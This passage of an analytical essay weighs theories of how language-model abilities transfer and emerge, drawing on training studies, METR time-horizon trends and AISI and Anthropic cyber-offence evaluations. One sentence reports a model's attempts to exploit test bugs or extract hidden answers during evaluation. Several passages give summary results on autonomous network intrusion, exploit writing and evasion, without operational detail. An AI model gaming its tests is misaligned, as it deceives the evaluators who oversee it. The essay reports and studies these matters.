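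Training in programming lowered the base model's MATH500 score from 56 to 51 per cent but raised the instruction-following version's from 69 to 72. Li and colleagues found that the rigid structure of the programming data made the base model format its answers to other questions inconsistently, so the marking program had trouble extracting them.

A model that already follows instructions should therefore give cleaner evidence. In *REASONING GYM*, Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025) trained such a model, with 3 billion parameters, on problems that a computer generates and checks. Training on games raised its algebra accuracy by 21.8 points, from 23.8 to 45.6 per cent. Training on algorithmic tasks raised algebra by 29.1 points and geometry from 0.8 to 23.2 per cent. A few scores fell by up to 2.3 points, which could be chance.

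These gains also fail the tetrad test. The products are 29.1 × 6.0 = 174 and 21.8 × 22.3 = 487 when algorithmic tasks and games are the sources and algebra and geometry are the targets. Games helped algebra a lot but geometry only a little, while algorithmic tasks helped both.

The algebra result is also hard to explain under mutualism. In a separate experiment, training on games raised the model's accuracy on an untrained game from 0 to only 3.3 per cent. Under mutualism, an ability that has hardly improved should do little more to improve others. Games and algebra more likely both need some habit, such as checking a candidate answer against the rules, and the model also lacked other skills that games require. Stojanovski and colleagues also rewarded correct formatting during training, and part of the early improvement came from learning the format.

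### Bringing out abilities or teaching them

Reinforcement learning starts from answers the model can already produce, so it may only bring out abilities learned in pretraining or improve the form of the answers. If so, a transfer matrix shows which kinds of training bring out existing abilities, not which abilities help others develop.

The strongest evidence for this objection comes from comparing two studies of the same base model. In the transfer matrix of Yang and colleagues, Qwen3-4B-Base starts at about 40 per cent in mathematics and 10 per cent in science. *Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model, without any further training, scored 71.6 per cent on the same mathematics test and 43.4 per cent on the Diamond subset of GPQA. These scores are higher than the 66.3 and 36.9 per cent it reached in the matrix after training in mathematics and in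 science. The testing conditions differed, but a model that can already score 43 per cent in science can rise from 10 to 37 per cent without learning any more science.

Yin and colleagues then trained the model on 5,000 prompts, varying the subject and the reward. Some runs used mathematics problems and a program that checked the answers. Others used a reward model, which is a separate AI model trained on human preferences. It scores a whole response without seeing a correct answer, so they could also train on ordinary conversation. The last column of the table shows the model's score on AlpacaEval, where another AI model judges responses to open-ended requests.

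| Training | MATH500 | GPQA | HumanEval | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 43.4 | 58.5 | 4.3 |
| Mathematics, checked answers | 79.8 | 43.4 | 82.9 | 29.9 |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8 | 49.0 | 81.1 | 34.3 |
| Conversation, reward model | 79.2 | 49.0 | 82.3 | 61.2 |

Training on conversation raised mathematics and programming scores about as much as training on mathematics did. A thousand conversation prompts raised the MATH500 score to 76.4 per cent and the HumanEval score to 83.5 per cent. The model could probably program already, since so little conversation is unlikely to have taught it. The differences on GPQA are small enough to be due to chance, since the Diamond subset has only 198 questions. Once the model could give usable answers, training on mathematics no longer clearly helped with science.

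But the gains didn't all come from better formatting. Yin and colleagues found that the base model lost only 1.8 per cent of the marks on MATH500 through badly presented answers. Reasoning errors fell from 26.6 per cent to about 20 per cent after training. They also measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct, on 90 hard competition problems. If training only made the model more consistent at problems it could already solve, the base model should catch up when allowed enough attempts. It was still behind at 32 attempts, though it might have caught up given hundreds.

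The paper does not include the same analysis for programming, where format may matter more. Before training, a larger model from the same family, with 8 billion parameters, scored 32.9 per cent on HumanEval, well below the smaller model's 58.5. After training in mathematics, it scored 87.2, slightly above the smaller model. The larger model probably scored lower at first because it was worse at presenting its programs, not because it was worse at programming.

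Answer format can badly distort a measure of transfer. The smaller model's GPQA score fell from 43.4 to 10.1 per cent after supervised fine-tuning on 5,000 written solutions to mathematics problems. That is well below chance, so the model must often have failed to give a usable answer.

The little evidence on larger models points the same way. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) repeated its transfer experiments on a model with 32 billion parameters. It reported that mathematics, programming and science, which are all well represented in pretraining text, gained substantially from training in other domains. The gains came mainly on easier benchmarks, while harder ones, such as competition mathematics, improved little or not at all. This is what one would expect if training in other domains brings out what a model partly knows but can't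 supply what it lacks.

The transfer in these experiments is probably mostly existing ability becoming usable, with some real improvement in reasoning. This distinction matters little for predicting what a model can do after training, but a good deal for the three theories. Mutualism is about how abilities grow, so it doesn't cover cases where training only makes an existing ability usable.

### Formal logic before language

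Pretraining avoids this problem, because a new network has no existing abilities to bring out. In *Logic Before Language*, Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026) trained a small network with random weights to predict the next step in formal proofs written entirely in symbols, using 2.5 billion tokens. They then replaced the parts of the network that handled particular symbols with new ones for English and trained the whole network on about 100 billion tokens of educational web text. The proofs contained no English words, so the network could not have learned from them how to format an answer in English.

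They compared this network with three others. One started directly on English. The other two began with the same amount of a different symbolic material, either nested brackets or simple procedures such as sorting a list. The researchers tested all four on 17 basic language tasks, including word forms and reading comprehension:

| First stage of training | Final accuracy on the 17 tasks | Final perplexity |
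|---|---|---|
| Formal logic | 87.4% | 11.07 |
| Nested brackets | 80.3% | 11.07 |
| None | 77.3% | 11.18 |
| Sorting and similar procedures | 76.8% | 11.09 |

The network that began with logic needed 36 billion fewer tokens of English to reach 80 per cent accuracy than the one that began without it. Extra training alone can't explain this, since the same amount of training on sorting didn't help. Formal proofs require a network to track which symbol stands for what and how statements depend on one another, and Cheng and colleagues argue that language depends on the same abstract operations.

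The size of the advantage is less certain. The researchers started with a larger set of tasks and kept only those on which at least one network with a symbolic first stage had reached 80 per cent. This would have excluded any task that only the ordinary network had mastered. On a separate test of grammar, all four networks did about equally well. The networks had 254 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and a larger one might learn the same operations from English without difficulty.

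The perplexity figures are evidence against the idea that pretraining loss is a model's g. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better. The logic and bracket networks reached the same perplexity, but their accuracy differed by 7 points. Du and colleagues had found that models with equal loss have about equal skills, but only among models trained on the same text. Here only about 2.5 per cent of the training text differed, and that was enough for networks with equal loss to differ in skill.

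### Will gains on checkable tasks carry over?

Anthropic and the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord have reached different conclusions about how much progress on tasks with checkable answers reveals about progress on other tasks.

In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), Ord begins by comparing how much information a model gets from pretraining and from reinforcement learning. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Ord estimates that each token gives the model about 3 bits during most of pretraining. In reinforcement learning on a checkable task, the model gets at most one bit per attempt, because it learns only whether the whole attempt succeeded, and an attempt can take from 10,000 to a million tokens. If the model already succeeds 90 per cent of the time, the result of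 an attempt gives it less than half a bit.

The totals can be small. In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, each run went through 5,000 problems 15 times, with eight answers per problem each time. Those 600,000 answers provide at most 600,000 bits. At 3 bits per token, pretraining would provide as much from 200,000 tokens, about the length of a long novel.

Ord suggests that reinforcement learning succeeds despite this because it teaches narrow tasks in great depth. He cites early systems from the AI company DeepMind, which learned to play Atari video games at a superhuman level, although training on one game usually made it harder to learn another. Pretraining, by contrast, covers every subject people write about, so progress on one benchmark used to come with progress in areas nobody had tested. Ord expects this to happen less as companies rely more on reinforcement learning. He presents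 this as a hypothesis and accepts that a limit on the amount of information is little evidence of how useful the information is.

Anthropic made a broader claim in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), writing that every capability it can measure, including less clear-cut ones such as code quality and success on open-ended tasks, "has so far followed the same curve". Claude's success rate on the most open-ended programming tasks that Anthropic staff gave it reached 76 per cent in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months.

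Anthropic also tested research judgement by asking several Claude models what they would have done next at 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken an unproductive direction. Another copy of Claude that could see how the work had turned out rated the model's suggestion better than the researcher's choice 51 per cent of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64 per cent for the best model of April 2026.

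The improvement between models is informative, but the 64 per cent doesn't mean that Claude has better judgement than the researchers, because the company deliberately chose moments when the researchers went wrong. On 127 other moments, when the researcher's choice was already good, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time. Claude's work was also judged by Claude in both the programming and the research tests.

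A more basic difficulty is that Anthropic reports how successive models have improved, but not why. If the company trained its models directly on open-ended programming and research, they could have improved at these without any transfer from checkable tasks. Both sides could then be right, since all the measured abilities might rise together because the developer works on all of them, while abilities that nobody trains or measures fall behind. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, Epoch AI found faster progress since reasoning models arrived in 2024, but its benchmarks mainly covered mathematics and programming, and it warns that tasks with less checkable answers may not have sped up as much.

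The small experiments count against part of Ord's argument. Training on a thousand conversation prompts improved performance in both mathematics and programming, and training in mathematics with checked answers raised the AlpacaEval score from 4.3 to 29.9. A small amount of information can have broad effects if it only selects among abilities the model already has.

These results also give some support to Ord's forecast, because the broad benefits seem to run out quickly. When models were trained on checked answers, their conversation scores levelled off far below the 61.2 that direct training achieved. A model trained on 46 times as many prompts, from many subjects, scored only 30.3. After a model has trained in one domain, training in another adds little and can do harm. If large models behave the same way, long runs of reinforcement learning will mostly improve performance in the domains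 they train. Testing this would require a transfer matrix measured on a large model late in its training, and no company appears to have published one.

### How the three theories fare

The table compares the main findings with each theory in its simple form.

| Finding | Latent factor | Mutualism | Sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different sources favour different targets | Against | For | For |
| One course of training raises some scores and lowers others | Against | For, if some couplings are negative | For in a neural network, against in Thomson's model |
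| Games training improves algebra but hardly improves games | Neutral | Against | For |
| A second domain adds little | Neutral | Against | For, if the first has removed a shared bottleneck |
| Formal logic speeds up the learning of language | Neutral | For | For |

Timing also counts against mutualism as an account of reinforcement learning. If training on conversation improved mathematics by first improving the ability to converse, the gains in mathematics should lag behind those in conversation. With 1,000 conversation prompts, the model had made 54 per cent of its eventual gain on AlpacaEval, but 63 per cent of its gain on MATH500 and all of its gain on HumanEval. Mutualism is more plausible in pretraining, where abilities do grow, but the evidence there so far doesn't distinguish it from sampling. Logic may help a network to learn language, as mutualism suggests, or the two may use the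 same operations, as sampling suggests.

Process overlap theory made the most successful prediction. It predicted that removing a shared bottleneck helps most where the learner already has the specific skills. In the transfer matrix, training in other domains helped mathematics most, science less, and logic and puzzles least. Yang and colleagues suspect that pretraining covered these domains in the same order, from most to least, but they didn't measure the coverage. The 32-billion-parameter model also gained most in well-covered domains.

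Sampling has an unfair advantage in such a comparison because a theorist can choose the shared processes after seeing the results. A fairer test measures the overlap first. Yang, Liu and colleagues recorded how training in each of six domains changed the model's weights, then calculated how closely the directions of change agreed. They then trained more often on domains whose changes agreed with those of the rest. This raised average accuracy by up to 2.8 points compared with a method that considered only how much the model was learning in each domain. The improvement is modest, but it came from overlap the researchers had measured directly instead of inferring it from the scores.

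## The order in which skills appear, and sudden broad jumps

A skill emerges when a model's score on it first passes a set level. In the latent-factor account, the order in which skills emerge should depend on how much g each one needs; under mutualism, on which other abilities help it; and under sampling, on which processes it shares with other skills. Researchers can look for these patterns in checkpoints from real training runs.

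### The order is similar in different models

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, tested models on 91 small tasks at about 20 checkpoints per model, within the first trillion tokens of pretraining. Fifty-three of the tasks were simple, such as copying a string, turning "run" into "running" or naming a country's capital. The other 38 were composites that chained simple operations, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING". The models had 410 million to 13 billion parameters and came from four families trained on different text.

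The researchers counted a task as learned at the first checkpoint where accuracy passed 80 per cent. The order in which models learned the tasks had an average correlation of 0.81 between pairs of models, ranging from 0.64 to 0.93. Every model learned copying early. Changes between capital and small letters came next, followed by word forms, translation, and finally many harder tasks.

The paper reports 45 pairs of models but describes only nine models, which make 36 pairs. Its table of correlations includes a tenth model, Pythia-2.8B, which accounts for the difference. Leaving that model out changes the average correlation only from 0.81 to 0.82.

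The definition of learning matters much more. Liu and colleagues repeated the analysis on the 36 pairs with other definitions:

| A task counts as learned when accuracy reaches | Average correlation | Range |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.86 | 0.60 to 0.96 |
| 80%, at three checkpoints in a row | 0.79 | 0.60 to 0.96 |
| Half of the model's own best score on the task | 0.53 | 0.09 to 0.87 |
| 80% of the model's own best score on the task | 0.50 | 0.08 to 0.77 |

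Liu and colleagues suggest that the relative definitions are unreliable because a weak model can reach half of its own best score and still be unable to do the task. That is reasonable, but the fixed thresholds can inflate the correlation between models. The researchers put every task that a model never learned into one group at the end of the order, so the orders of two models that fail to learn the same tasks will correlate well even if the models learn the rest in different orders. Among tasks that both models learn, the true agreement about order is probably somewhat below 0.81.

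In 54 of 76 cases, the composite emerged no earlier than either of its parts. It came before one part in 19 cases and before both in 3. If the order were random, the composite would come last in only about 25 cases. But this pattern doesn't show that a model has to master the parts before it can start on the combination. If a model does each of two operations correctly 80 per cent of the time, and the errors are independent, it gets both right 64 per cent of the time. The composite reaches 80 per cent only when each part reaches about 89 per cent, so it would come last even if all three improved together.

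Another of their results bears more directly on sampling. For each task, the researchers summarized the model's internal activity while it answered correctly. They used the similarity between these summaries to predict how accuracy on a composite task would change during training, without using that task's own scores. The predictions were off by an average of 11 percentage points across nine models. Tasks with similar internal processes therefore tended to improve at similar times, as sampling predicts. The predictions worked partly because some tasks were near-duplicates, such as translating French into uppercase English and translating Spanish into uppercase English. When the researchers predicted from simple tasks alone, the average error rose to 24 points.

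### The timing is partly random

Attention heads are the components of a language model that select which earlier tokens it uses to predict the next one. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied how these heads develop in models with 14 to 410 million parameters. They used ten training runs at each size, each starting from different random weights.

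One task was to continue a sequence of numbers that had already appeared once. Some of the smaller models learned this, and others of the same size never did. All ten models at each of the two largest sizes learned it, but at different points in training. Larger models learned it earlier on average.

Within a run, the model's probability for the right answer stayed close to zero, then jumped between one checkpoint and the next. At the same point, some attention heads went from spreading their attention evenly to focusing on particular tokens. To test whether this caused the jump, Baherwani and colleagues copied the new attention patterns of up to 16 heads into the last checkpoint before it. This recovered most of the improvement, so the missing patterns had been the bottleneck. The tasks were elementary and the models tiny, and the researchers leave open whether the same holds for more sophisticated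 skills.

They also trained a small network on an artificial problem with 16 outputs, each depending on a different set of three inputs. The outputs were equally hard by design. The network learned them abruptly, and networks with different starting weights learned them in different orders.

This helps explain how the order of skills can be stable although their timing is random. Luck decides the order of skills that are about equally hard, but it rarely puts a very hard skill before a very easy one. Suppose that the typical learning times of different tasks have a variance of D, and that luck adds a variance of R to each task separately in each run. The correlation between the learning times in two runs is then

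D / (D + R).

This equals 0.81 when R is 0.23 times D, so the standard deviation due to luck is almost half that due to difficulty. The timing of skills can therefore vary substantially by chance even when the correlation is 0.81. Luck that speeds up or delays a whole run doesn't affect the order.

Billa (2026), in *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers*, trained networks of six sizes, from 405,000 to 151 million parameters, on eight tasks at once. At the middle level of difficulty, every network learned to copy, reverse, compare, sort and check parity (whether a string contains an odd or even number of ones) before it learned addition, multiplication or modular arithmetic. But three networks learned multiplication before modular arithmetic, and three learned it after. Parity took from 600 to 3,700 training steps to learn, and the larger networks were not consistently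 faster.

The latent-factor account predicts that skills will appear in a stable order from easy to hard, since a single rising ability would reach each task's level of difficulty in turn. This order is weak evidence for the account, because harder tasks would tend to come later under the other two theories as well. The random order among equally hard tasks fits the sampling theory better, if a network finds each process partly by luck. A defender of g could attribute that randomness to the part of each skill that doesn't depend on g.

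### Quanta and combinations of skills

Two theories from 2023 describe language models much as Thomson described minds. Eric Michaud and colleagues proposed that a network learns a very large number of separate skills, which they called quanta, roughly in order of how much each reduces the loss. The network learns each quantum abruptly, but the loss falls smoothly because there are so many of them and most have a tiny effect.

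Suppose, for example, that the most useful quantum reduces the loss by 1, the second by 1/4, the third by 1/9, and quantum number k by 1/k². After the network has learned the first n quanta, the loss that it could still remove is

1/(n + 1)² + 1/(n + 2)² + 1/(n + 3)² + …,

which is about 1/n. Ten quanta leave about 0.1 and a hundred leave about 0.01. Each step is sudden, yet a graph of the loss looks like a smooth curve.

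Quanta resemble Thomson's bonds, except that a quantum is either present or absent and the network acquires them in a particular order. If all models acquired the same quanta in the same order, the number of quanta a model had acquired would determine all its scores and would behave just like g. Two models with the same number of quanta can have different strengths only if the order varies, as it did in the networks that learned 16 equally hard outputs.

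Liu and colleagues point out a practical weakness in the theory. Researchers have to look for the quanta after training, and what they find often doesn't correspond to any recognizable skill. The theory also treats quanta as independent, so it explains little about how they combine.

Sanjeev Arora and Anirudh Goyal proposed a theory in which each piece of text draws on a random handful of skills, much as Thomson's tests draw on random bonds. They showed that when loss falls, a model improves at single skills and at combinations of skills at the same time. A simplified calculation shows why combinations can benefit so much. A model that uses each skill correctly 90 per cent of the time gets five skills right together 59 per cent of the time. If it halves its error rate, raising its accuracy on each skill to 95 per cent, it can get ten skills right together 60 per cent of the time, even if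 it has never practised that particular combination.

### What could make many skills jump at once

In the latent-factor account, a steady rise in g doesn't make many skills jump together. In the S-shaped equation that Ho and colleagues fitted to benchmark scores, with a slope of 1, raising capability from 0 to 1 increases the score on a benchmark with a difficulty of 0 from 50 to 73 per cent, but on a benchmark with a difficulty of 4 only from 2 to 5 per cent. Scores on benchmarks of different difficulty rise steeply at different times, so a jump across easy and hard benchmarks alike requires a jump in g itself. Such a jump is quite possible between generations of AI models, because a developer can greatly increase training compute.

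Under sampling theory, a broad jump can occur when a model acquires a process that many tasks share. Every task for which the model already has the other necessary processes then improves at once, as happens when a bottleneck disappears.

The other way needs no sudden event inside the model. If a task has n parts, the model has to get all of them right, and it gets each right with probability p independently of the others, its chance of success is pⁿ:

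| Reliability on each part | One part | Five parts | Twenty parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 33% | 1% |
| 90% | 90% | 59% | 12% |
| 95% | 95% | 77% | 36% |
| 99% | 99% | 95% | 82% |

When a model's reliability on each part of a task rises from 80 to 95 per cent, its success rate on five-part tasks rises from 33 to 77 per cent. When reliability rises from 95 to 99 per cent, the model goes from usually failing twenty-part tasks to usually completing them. If many tasks depend on the same parts, they all improve over the same period. The calculation exaggerates the effect for a model that can notice a mistake and try again, since one error doesn't ruin the task.

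Mutualism predicts broad jumps only when the couplings between abilities are already close to the threshold for runaway growth. In the example with sixteen abilities, raising the coupling from 0.05 to 0.06 increases the amplification factor from 4 to 10 and each ability's final level from 12 to 30. Raising it from 0.02 to 0.03 increases the factor only from 1.4 to 1.8.

These jumps would take some time. With equal couplings, the growth equation reduces to a logistic curve with the same growth rate, a, and a higher ceiling. If the couplings change after the abilities have reached 12, the abilities cover half the distance to 30 in about a quarter of the time they took to grow from 0.05 to 6. Such a jump should also strengthen the general factor, because the correlation between abilities rises from 0.51 to 0.87 as they settle at the new level. Neither of the sampling routes requires the general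 factor to strengthen.

### Is emergence an artefact of scoring?

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues described capabilities that were absent in smaller language models and appeared suddenly in larger ones. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that all-or-nothing scoring made these jumps appear. If a test counts an answer only when all five digits are right, a model that improves from 80 to 95 per cent on each digit will go from 33 to 77 per cent on the test. Partial-credit scoring would show steady improvement.

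This is the same arithmetic as in the table of parts, so Schaeffer and colleagues described one way sampling can produce a jump. Whether to call the jump an artefact depends on how people use the skill. Partial credit makes sense for a translation, but much less for a program that has to run or a network attack that fails if any step fails.

Later work supports both sides. Billa tracked the log probability that the networks gave to correct answers. This measure passed the midpoint of its range 3 to 15 times earlier in training than accuracy passed 50 per cent. The sudden rise in accuracy therefore followed a long build-up that wasn't visible in the accuracy scores, as Schaeffer and colleagues would expect. But at that earlier point the networks got only 0 to 15 per cent of the answers right, so Billa doesn't consider the skill acquired by then.

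Baherwani and colleagues object that their jumps appeared in the probability of the correct token, which is a continuous measure. This doesn't settle the question, because a probability can jump while its logarithm rises steadily. If the loss on a token falls from 7 to 5 to 3 to 1, the probability rises from 0.1 to 0.7 to 5 to 37 per cent. Their experiment with copied attention patterns is better evidence, because it identifies a change inside the model that produces the skill.

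They also cite work by Rosie Zhao and colleagues that reverses the mirage argument. All-or-nothing scoring can create apparent jumps, but averaging scores across models can also hide real ones. On many tasks, models of the same size with different starting weights either succeed reliably or fail completely, and the proportion that succeed grows with size. If two of ten small models succeed and seven of ten larger ones do, the average score rises smoothly with size even though no single model has half-learned the task.

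### Time horizons and reasoning models

The longest-running record of how fast AI agents improve comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons on METR's largely software-based tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models reached a time horizon of 27 hours on new and harder tasks.

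The table of parts suggests how to interpret this. Suppose that a model is equally likely to make a fatal mistake in every hour of a task. Its chance of completing a task of length T is then

2^(−T/H),

where H is its time horizon. If the model halves its rate of mistakes, H doubles. So a steady doubling of the horizon means a steady fall in mistakes, with no jump in the underlying reliability. On any single long task, however, each doubling replaces the chance of success with its square root. A chance of 10 per cent becomes 32, then 56, then 75. At 3.6 months per doubling, a task goes from usually failing to usually succeeding in less than a year.

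The steady trend is evidence against frequent broad jumps, but it can't rule out small ones. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyses the trend, allowing for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks, and finds that the doubling time changes by less than 10 per cent. The horizons themselves are much less certain, and a consistent error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

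An apparent jump earlier in 2026 shows how hard it is to tell a sudden gain from steady growth. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours, and that Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had one of about twelve. But the 95 per cent confidence interval for the second figure ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. A doubling time of 3.6 months would have produced a horizon of about eight hours, well within that range. Cheating makes the estimates still less certain. METR (2026) found that the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how the evaluators treated its attempts to exploit bugs in the tests or extract hidden answers.

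METR's tasks mostly have answers that a program can check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models did worse on tasks that require judgement. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful, and the models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments. Judgement may still be improving, since Kinniment and colleagues also found gains on tasks that are hard to score, and evaluation designs can get better before any of them is useful. Even so, a smooth trend in software is weak evidence of how evenly other abilities are rising.

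Reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, are the best candidate so far for a broad jump. Epoch AI found that after they arrived, progress sped up on three of the four measures it examined. The exception was WeirdML V2, a test of machine-learning programming on unusual problems. If reasoning training had raised a single common cause, progress on that measure should have sped up too. The evidence is weak, however, because Epoch AI had only about a year of earlier WeirdML scores.

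The pattern fits the sampling theory fairly well, since a shared process such as checking one's own work would help mainly on tasks that benefit from long reasoning. It doesn't look like a jump caused by stronger couplings, which should have raised the correlations between benchmarks. Krakauer's figures show those correlations falling when reasoning models arrived, although the figures cover too few models to be strong evidence.

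### A network that one generation never beat and the next always did

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether models can break into simulated company networks without human help. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports results on its hardest network, which has strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026), GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12. The testers had switched off the models' safeguards, and the network had no active defenders. A setup error also gave the models more initial access than AISI intended.

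A small improvement in the reliability of each step may be enough to take a model from failing every run of an attack to succeeding in every run. Eleven successes in eleven runs suggest a true success rate above about 76 per cent. If GPT-5.6 Sol had 12 attempts and failed them all, its true rate was probably below 22 per cent. In an attack with 32 equally difficult steps, raising the reliability of each step from about 95 to 99 per cent would be enough to raise the overall success rate from 22 to 76 per cent.

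Results on smaller tasks support this explanation. The security company Irregular also compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives their average success on individual challenges:

| Type of challenge | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated attacks on networks | 94% | 100% |
| Finding and exploiting vulnerabilities | 85% | 100% |
| Evading detection | 51% | 52% |

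Raising a model's success rate on such challenges from 85 to 100 per cent would raise its chance of completing ten in a row from 20 to 100 per cent. The lack of progress in evasion is a problem for the latent-factor account, because a jump in g should raise every ability that depends on it, and evasion had plenty of room to improve. But one exception is not much evidence, and evasion may depend only weakly on general ability. Nobody was watching for intruders on AISI's network, and evasion could become the bottleneck on a network where people are.

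Steady improvement in reliability may not fully explain the rise. If mistakes occur at a constant rate, as assumed earlier, going from 22 to 76 per cent takes about two and a half doublings of the time horizon, or nine months at METR's pace. The actual rise took much less time, since METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol before its release in June 2026 and AISI published its results on 1 December. Offensive skill may have been improving faster than METR's trend, or GPT-6 Astra may have acquired an ability that Sol lacked altogether. AISI reports that both Astra models did original security research during the test, which could be that ability. To tell a new ability from many small improvements, one would need to know more than the number of successful runs, including how far Sol got in each attempt and whether it always stopped at the same obstacle.

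Models improved more gradually at attacking an earlier network. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed a simpler 32-step attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and that a later checkpoint of the same model completed it in 6 of 10. With only ten attempts each, the difference could be due to chance, but it suggests that the jump on the harder test looks sudden partly because only finished models were compared, not the checkpoints between them.

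### Warning signs

Someone who believes in a common cause should watch general measures, such as training compute, pretraining loss and capability indices, and expect a break in any of them to show up on all tasks, including ones developers have never seen. Such a break may already have happened. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports an estimate that Anthropic's models have improved almost twice as fast since October 2025 on a benchmark index called AECI. METR thought AI assistance probably caused much of the gain but had no decisive evidence.

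If AI assistance is the cause, the acceleration also resembles mutualism, with the developer linking one skill to others. A model that programs better helps its developer build a successor that does many things better. Mutualism implies that researchers should measure the strength of such links. The warning sign would be if the same amount of training in one domain improved other domains more in each new model than in the last, or if the general factor grew stronger. The small experiments in the previous section showed the opposite, since the benefits of training in a second domain soon ran out. But they did not test this loop through the developer, which could strengthen even if transfer within each model stayed weak.

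If the sampling account is right, overall scores are a poor guide to upcoming jumps, because a model can fail a long task every time until shortly before it succeeds almost every time. Evaluators should test the skills a task requires separately and look for tasks where a model lacks only one. They should also use measures that give partial credit, such as the number of steps completed or the probability of the right answer.

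Signs inside the model may come earlier still. Billa trained a simple classifier on the networks' internal activity, and it could pick out the correct answer at checkpoints where the network could not yet give it. Billa also proposes a broader sign, a drop and recovery in the number of dimensions that a network uses to represent a task. This pattern appeared before the networks learned any of the hard tasks they mastered, and about 49,000 training steps before a 2.8-billion-parameter model learned logical deduction. But in the small networks the drop happened within the first thousand steps for every task, so it would precede anything they learned late. The classifier is more useful to an evaluator, if the evaluator already knows which skill to look for.

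## Dangerous abilities and bad behaviour that spread beyond their training

Abilities with harmful uses, such as finding security flaws in software, and dispositions, such as a tendency to deceive users, can both spread beyond the tasks a developer chose to train. A model can have either without the other. For example, a model that can break into a company's network may refuse to do it, and a small model that can't hack anything may still give malicious advice.

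### Cyber abilities without cyber training

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that is unusually good at computer security. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, tested how well it could write exploits, which are programs or inputs that use a flaw in software to take control of it. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits when the researchers repeated the experiment. They write that Anthropic did not explicitly train the model to do this, and that the ability was a "downstream consequence" of improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy. The same improvements made the model better at repairing flaws.

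Outside evaluators confirm the improvement but not its source, because only Anthropic knows what it trained the model on. Epoch AI gathered about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks and called the model a major advance in exploit development. The AI Security Institute called it a step up in a field where models were already improving fast. A model "not explicitly trained" in these skills could still have learned them from related material, because pretraining text probably includes descriptions of past attacks, and learning to program includes learning to track down bugs.

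Anthropic's later models provide better evidence. *Introducing Claude Opus 5* says Anthropic intentionally avoided training Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5 on cyber tasks. Opus 5 improved a great deal anyway. The table gives results from the *System Card* (2026), with Claude Mythos 5 for comparison.

| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds a flaw in open-source software | 38.5% of targets | 79.4% | 80% |
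| Takes full control of that software | 0 targets | 4 | 13 |
| Makes at least some progress on a Firefox exploit | 68.8% of attempts | 87.2% | 90.0% |
| Completes the Firefox exploit | 8.8% of attempts | 52.4% | 88.4% |
| Completes a simulated attack with several stages | 24.4% of attempts | 33.7% | 47.0% |

Opus 5 nearly matched Mythos 5 at finding security flaws but was far behind at exploiting them, although the two models are comparable on many tests outside security. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, attributes part of the gap to Opus 5's lack of cyber training. If that is right, exploitation depends partly on something that general training doesn't supply, which counts against the theory that a single common cause explains ability across domains.

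The table doesn't establish this. The gap may only reflect difficulty, as with the easy and hard benchmarks earlier, because exploiting a flaw is harder than finding it. And the comparison shows the effect of omitting cyber training only if Mythos 5 received such training.

Avoiding cyber training did not prevent the models from gaining cyber ability. Opus 5 completed six times as many Firefox exploits as Opus 4.8, though neither had trained on such tasks. All three theories allow for this, but sampling theory gives the most specific explanation. Repairing a flaw and exploiting it both begin with reading the code and working out how it could fail, so training on repair strengthens most of the processes needed for exploitation.

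Anthropic has also tried to limit cyber ability directly, and ITPro quotes it as saying that it experimented with efforts to "differentially reduce" cyber capabilities while training Claude Opus 4.7. *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, by thezvi, summarises the model's test results and describes its cyber ability as similar to that of Opus 4.6, even though it was more capable overall. This suggests that a developer can keep one ability roughly constant while others improve, but comparing two models can't show that Anthropic's efforts were the reason.

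### Leaving one subject out of pretraining

A developer can also try to prevent an ability by filtering the relevant text out of the pretraining data. The three theories predict different results.

In the latent-factor account, filtering removes only the part of the ability specific to that subject and leaves the part that comes from g. The ability should therefore survive in a weaker form and recover as models become more capable. If g accounts for most of the ability, filtering is almost useless.

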